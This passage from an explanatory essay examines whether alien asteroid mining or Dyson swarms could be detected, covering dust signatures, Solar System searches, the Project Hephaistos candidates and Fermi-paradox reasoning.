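One sign of mining would be a disc with much less iron, nickel and rarer metals such as platinum than its star's composition suggests, since miners would probably want these metals. Such a shortage would be hard to confirm, because several different mixtures of minerals usually fit the same spectrum. Astronomers have detected iron and nickel in the young disc around Beta Pictoris, but only as gas that comes and goes, which evaporating comets explain well. Missing silicates would be even weaker evidence,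 because heat can turn them into crystals that lack the usual infrared signal, and miners would have little reason to take a material that is abundant on rocky planets.

Mining could also alter the range of fragment sizes. Where collisions steadily grind rock into dust, the number of fragments of size a is proportional to a^(−3.5), giving roughly 300 pieces about 1 cm across for every piece about 10 cm across. If mining machines crushed rock more finely, producing waste with an exponent of −4.5, there would be about 3,000. Forgan and Elvis found that such waste would noticeably change the mix of sizes below about a centimetre. Coarser waste would also be detectable, but they think miners would avoid making it, because large loose fragments would endanger the mine and carry off valuable material. Miners would also want to collect their dust before it clogged the machinery, so the most careful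 operators would be the hardest to detect. The star HD 172555 already has an unusually large share of fine dust, and a high-speed collision between two large bodies accounts for it.

The third sign is heat or dust in unexpected places. Miners would probably start close to their home planet, where natural collisions might produce little dust. Drilling could melt rock into glass or vaporise it into silicon monoxide gas. Because hot dust cools within minutes, a busy mining industry might make the disc flicker, and the disc might dim if strikes or political disputes stopped work everywhere at once. The flicker would be tiny compared with the disc's total light, and violent natural collisions also produce glass and silicon monoxide.

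Forgan and Elvis conclude that no single sign would be proof, because each has a simpler natural explanation. Several signs in the same system would be harder to explain away, but Forgan and Elvis would treat even that as a reason to study the system more closely, not as a discovery.

### Why slow mining leaves no trace in the dust

Starlight pushes the finest dust out of a disc. Around Vega this happens to grains smaller than about four thousandths of a millimetre. Forgan and Elvis therefore compare how long the mining takes with how long starlight takes to clear the dust:

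**χ = t(mine)/t(blow)**

The model multiplies the amount of fine dust from mining by e^(−χ). If mining were instantaneous, χ would be zero and all the dust would remain. At χ = 10, only 0.005% remains. At χ = 1,000, the dust looks natural again, and the only lasting change is a shortage of large bodies, which telescopes cannot see directly.

The paper's example is an asteroid 100 km across that is one-tenth iron ore. Mining it at a billion tonnes of iron a year would take about 100,000 years, while starlight would clear the dust in 100 to 1,000 years. Those figures give a χ of 100 to 1,000, but the paper prints 500 to 5,000, which would require about 500,000 years of mining. The discrepancy does not affect the paper's conclusion about slow mining, because e^(−100) is already practically zero.

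It does affect their next step, which assumes that future miners work 10 to 100 times faster. χ then falls to between 1 and 100 using the corrected range, compared with 5 to 500 using the printed one. Fast mining would therefore be somewhat easier to detect than they supposed. At 3% growth a year, the rate they cite for iron mining, mining would become 100 times faster in only about 156 years.

The exponential factor also removes too much dust. It would be right if miners released all their dust on the first day and astronomers looked only after mining had ended. If miners released it steadily, the disc would contain about 1/χ of the total at any moment, or 1% when χ is 100. A civilisation that stripped a whole belt could therefore make a lot of dust, but not for long. If the work took 500 years and the fine dust lasted another 1,000, astronomers who looked at a random moment in a billion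 years would have about a 1 in 670,000 chance of seeing the dust.

Larger fragments would last longer, because collisions must grind them down before starlight can remove them. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that an artificial disc could remain detectable long after its makers stopped work.

But natural discs fade as well, since nothing replaces the large bodies that collisions destroy. Forgan and Elvis put the lifetime of a typical disc at tens of millions of years, and expect that most systems a billion years older than Earth no longer have one. This is a serious problem for the test. The brightest discs tend to surround young stars, such as Vega, which is less than a billion years old. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a species that could build spacecraft, so any miners at Vega would probably have come from another system. Around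 older stars, astronomers cannot yet detect a belt as sparse as the Solar System's, so they could not tell whether somebody had removed one.

### Has anyone mined the Solar System?

The nearest asteroids are much easier to inspect. In 1978 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis proposed looking for extraterrestrials in our own belt, which would offer visitors minerals and sunlight. Haqq-Misra, Ashtari and colleagues (2022) write in *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* that a search might find unexplained heat from a working mine, or excavations, discarded equipment or spent nuclear fuel left at an abandoned one. They could list only a handful of technosignature searches anywhere in the Solar System, none of which had targeted the asteroid belt.

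Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, calculated how little such limited searching can establish. They considered alien probes between one and ten metres across. If the odds that a region contains one are even to begin with, and astronomers find nothing after searching a fraction f of it in enough detail, then

**chance that the region is empty = 1/(2 − f)**

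At most half of the Moon's surface was thought to have been searched well enough, which raises the chance from 50% to no more than 67%. For the asteroid and Kuiper belts, the fraction was at most a thousandth, which raises the chance to no more than 50.03%.

Spacecraft have taken many more pictures since then, but Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, report that nobody has yet found a candidate artificial structure or used the pictures to set a numerical limit on such structures. They think the search would be cheap, because software can scan existing images for anything unusual. One such program picked out the Apollo 17 lander on the Moon, along with recent impacts and volcanic pits. Traces might survive for hundreds of millions of years on bodies without weather or moving crust.

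Stripping an asteroid belt would be much easier to notice than a ten-metre probe. The main belt is still there, so nobody has stripped it in its present form. If an advanced civilisation has ever been within reach of it, that is direct evidence against the idea that every belt within such a civilisation's reach eventually disappears.

The belt may once have been much more massive, though. If the solid material that formed the planets was distributed smoothly around the Sun, the region between Mars and Jupiter should have started with roughly as much mass as Earth. It now has about 0.04% of that. Someone determined to find evidence of ancient mining could attribute the difference to it.

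Planetary scientists have natural explanations for the shortage of material in the asteroid belt. Jupiter's gravity, and perhaps that of growing planets inside the belt, could have stretched and tilted the orbits of most bodies until they hit a planet, fell into the Sun or left the Solar System. *The Empty Primordial Asteroid Belt* (Raymond and Izidoro, 2017) suggests instead that the region may have formed almost empty and acquired its asteroids from elsewhere. The surviving asteroids fit a natural history well. Many have tilted, elongated orbits, which gravitational stirring would produce and mining would not. The mix of asteroid sizes also seems to have been steady for about four billion years, so most of the loss probably happened early, when few civilisations could have existed. The same shortage around another star would be far more ambiguous, because nobody could track individual asteroids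 there.

Visitors who took only a little would be much harder to rule out. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers machines that mined asteroids for just enough material to copy themselves. They would have a strong reason to avoid waste, since each extra process would require more equipment to copy. They could purify iron, nickel and cobalt with a gas that would leave no deposit. Breaking down rock with acid could leave clays, but asteroids also have natural clays, and heated clays look much like the surfaces of common dark asteroids. Porcelain insulators would be unmistakable, but an efficient machine would probably repair or reuse its parts rather than discard them.

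Ellery concludes that chemical evidence of mining on asteroids is unlikely and recommends searching the Moon instead. Probes that built nuclear reactors there might have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. This prediction is more specific, but it assumes that the probes chose the Moon as a base and used reactors. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* proposes sifting a cubic metre of lunar soil for microscopic fragments of technology that may have drifted in from other stars, a search that does not depend on probes having visited the solar system.

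### Searching for waste heat

Astronomers have looked much harder for civilisations that use a large share of their star's energy. Whatever a Dyson swarm does with starlight, it must eventually give off nearly all the energy as heat. A star with a swarm would therefore look dimmer than usual in visible light and brighter in the infrared. If the swarm catches a fraction γ of the starlight, then

**waste heat = γ × the star's power output**

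Early searches used a satellite catalogue of about 250,000 infrared sources, and most looked for complete swarms. In a 2022 study, Suazo and colleagues examined more than 100 million stars and set upper limits on how many could have partial swarms. The limits depend on a swarm's temperature, size and distance, and the lowest is about 1 in 100,000 stars. Even that limit would allow a million swarms in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The true number could be zero, because the limit counts every star with unexplained infrared light as a possible swarm.

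In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues then tried to identify individual candidates. They began with about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and kept the 320,000 that the WISE space telescope had detected at two long infrared wavelengths. They compared each star with 220,745 models of swarms that catch at least a tenth of the starlight. About 11,000 fitted well enough. After they removed young stars in dusty clouds, weak detections and images in which two objects overlapped, seven candidates remained. All were red dwarfs, the smallest and most common kind of star.

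Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) raised doubts by reporting radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, labelled A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely produce steady radio emission that strong, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do. Sharper radio images later confirmed that the source near G was such a galaxy. WISE's images are so blurred at the relevant infrared wavelengths that a star and a galaxy several arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) merge into one object.

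Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the stars themselves looked like ordinary adult red dwarfs, and added three similar candidates, H, I and J. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared light came from the stars' positions. The best evidence came from the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, report that each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky and billions of light-years behind it. At the longest wavelength in the Webb images, the star supplies only about 2% of D's light and 10% of E's.

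| Candidates | Evidence by mid-2026 | Source of the extra infrared light |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra | background galaxies |
| G | sharp radio images and infrared positions | almost certainly a background galaxy |
| B, C | infrared light displaced from the star, towards a faint object | probably background galaxies |
| A | radio source in line with the star | probably a background galaxy |
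| F, H, J | marginal signs of another object | unsettled |
| I | no obvious sign of another object | unsettled |

Archival checks found no obvious contamination of candidate I, but that is weak evidence that there is none. The same checks found no obvious contamination of candidate D, and Webb later detected a galaxy there. Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

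They also explain why the original team underestimated this risk. The team calculated a chance of about 1 in 80,000 that a suitable galaxy would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star. It applied that chance to the about 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the long wavelengths, which gives two or three accidental alignments. But some stars were in that group only because a galaxy behind them made them look bright enough. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments, although later checks would have removed many of them.

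Searches of whole galaxies have not found a swarm-building civilisation. In 2015 Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which more than 85% of the starlight had apparently become waste heat.

These surveys look for projects much larger than asteroid mining. In the last year of the 495-year schedule for the main belt, miners would process 8.4 × 10¹⁶ tonnes of rock. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the waste heat would average about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ watts, or one part in 14 million of the Sun's output. The Hephaistos models start at a tenth of a star's output. A civilisation could therefore turn its whole asteroid belt into habitats and produce only about a millionth of the waste heat this search could detect.

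Finding a swarm would not prove that its builders had stripped their asteroids, because a swarm made of the thinnest collectors could catch a tenth of the starlight with less than 1% of the mass of our main asteroid belt.

### What can a failed search show?

Suppose there are two hypotheses about stripping. On one, each civilisation has a 90% chance of doing it, and on the other the chance is 10%. An observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. Suppose also that astronomers would detect half of all cases of stripping. If N civilisations exist within range, each strips its asteroids with probability s, and astronomers detect a fraction d of the cases, then

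**chance of finding nothing = (1 − s·d)ᴺ**

With ten civilisations, the chance of finding nothing is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, if the 90% hypothesis is true, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the 10% hypothesis is true. Finding nothing would therefore cut the probability of the 90% hypothesis from 50% to 0.4%.

That result depends on knowing that the ten civilisations exist. If there is a 90% chance that there are none at all, a failed search has a probability of 90.03% under the 90% hypothesis and 95.99% under the other, so the probability of the 90% hypothesis falls only to 48%.

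| Civilisations in range, if any | Chance that none exists | Share of cases detectable | Probability of the 90% hypothesis after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 48% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 37% |
| 10 | 0 | 1% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1% | 0.03% |

In the third case, the failed search provides more information about whether civilisations exist than about what they do. The chance that the ten civilisations are there falls from 10% to about 3%.

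Real searches are closer to the rows with 1%, or worse. Dust from mining clears quickly, mature planetary systems have little dust, and waste-heat surveys would miss nearly every civilisation that stripped only its belt. A civilisation might also be waiting for a colder universe, as the aestivation hypothesis suggests. Finding no stripping so far should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of how likely it is, unless they are sure civilisations are extremely common.

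The calculation also treats civilisations as independent. If a shared reason leads nearly all of them to strip their belts, or nearly all to refrain, then ten civilisations provide little more evidence than one.

### The Fermi question

The Fermi question is the same problem on a larger scale. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that the absence of visitors is good evidence that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy. Henrique and colleagues, discussing his argument, note that self-replicating probes could cover the Milky Way in a small fraction of its age. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu reply that people have not searched well enough to know that no probes are here.

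Sandberg, the engineer Eric Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that an empty galaxy should not have surprised anyone. In their example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and a civilisation appears around a star only if nine independent conditions all hold, each with a probability between 0 and 20%. If every probability is 10%, the middle value, each star has a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation. The galaxy would then have 100 civilisations on average and practically no chance of being empty. But when they picked each probability at random from the whole range, the galaxy was empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low probabilities can make the combined chance tiny.

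"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses the much wider uncertainty in real estimates, allows for the lack of alien sightings, and puts the chance that humans are alone in the Milky Way at between 53% and 99.6%. If those were the chances that no civilisation exists within range, and there would otherwise be ten, a failed search would reduce the probability of the 90% hypothesis to between 40% and 49.9%. This calculation somewhat understates the effect of a failed search because it counts the lack of sightings twice, but it also overstates the effect by ignoring how small an area the best surveys cover.

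Hanson and three colleagues explain the silence differently in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They start from the view that humans appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history. They suggest that this is because "loud" civilisations, which expand rapidly and visibly transform what they occupy, will eventually fill most of space and prevent newcomers from evolving there. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that our descendants might meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

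Humans would not see a fast-expanding civilisation coming until late, because it would follow closely behind its own light. One that set out from a billion light-years away at nine-tenths of the speed of light would arrive only about 111 million years after its departure became visible. Anyone who could have seen it much earlier would probably live in territory it had already taken. Civilisations elsewhere could therefore be using asteroids, planets and stars on a huge scale without astronomers seeing any sign of it. This argument depends on humans having appeared early in the universe's history, which depends on disputed assumptions about how many improbable steps evolution had to take and whether life can arise around long-lived red dwarfs.

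The model is also discouraging for the search for "quiet" civilisations, which do not expand. If loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones, we should expect another quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of them become loud. A civilisation that stripped its own asteroids and stayed at home would be quiet, and astronomers could find it only by the faint, ambiguous signs that Forgan and Elvis described.
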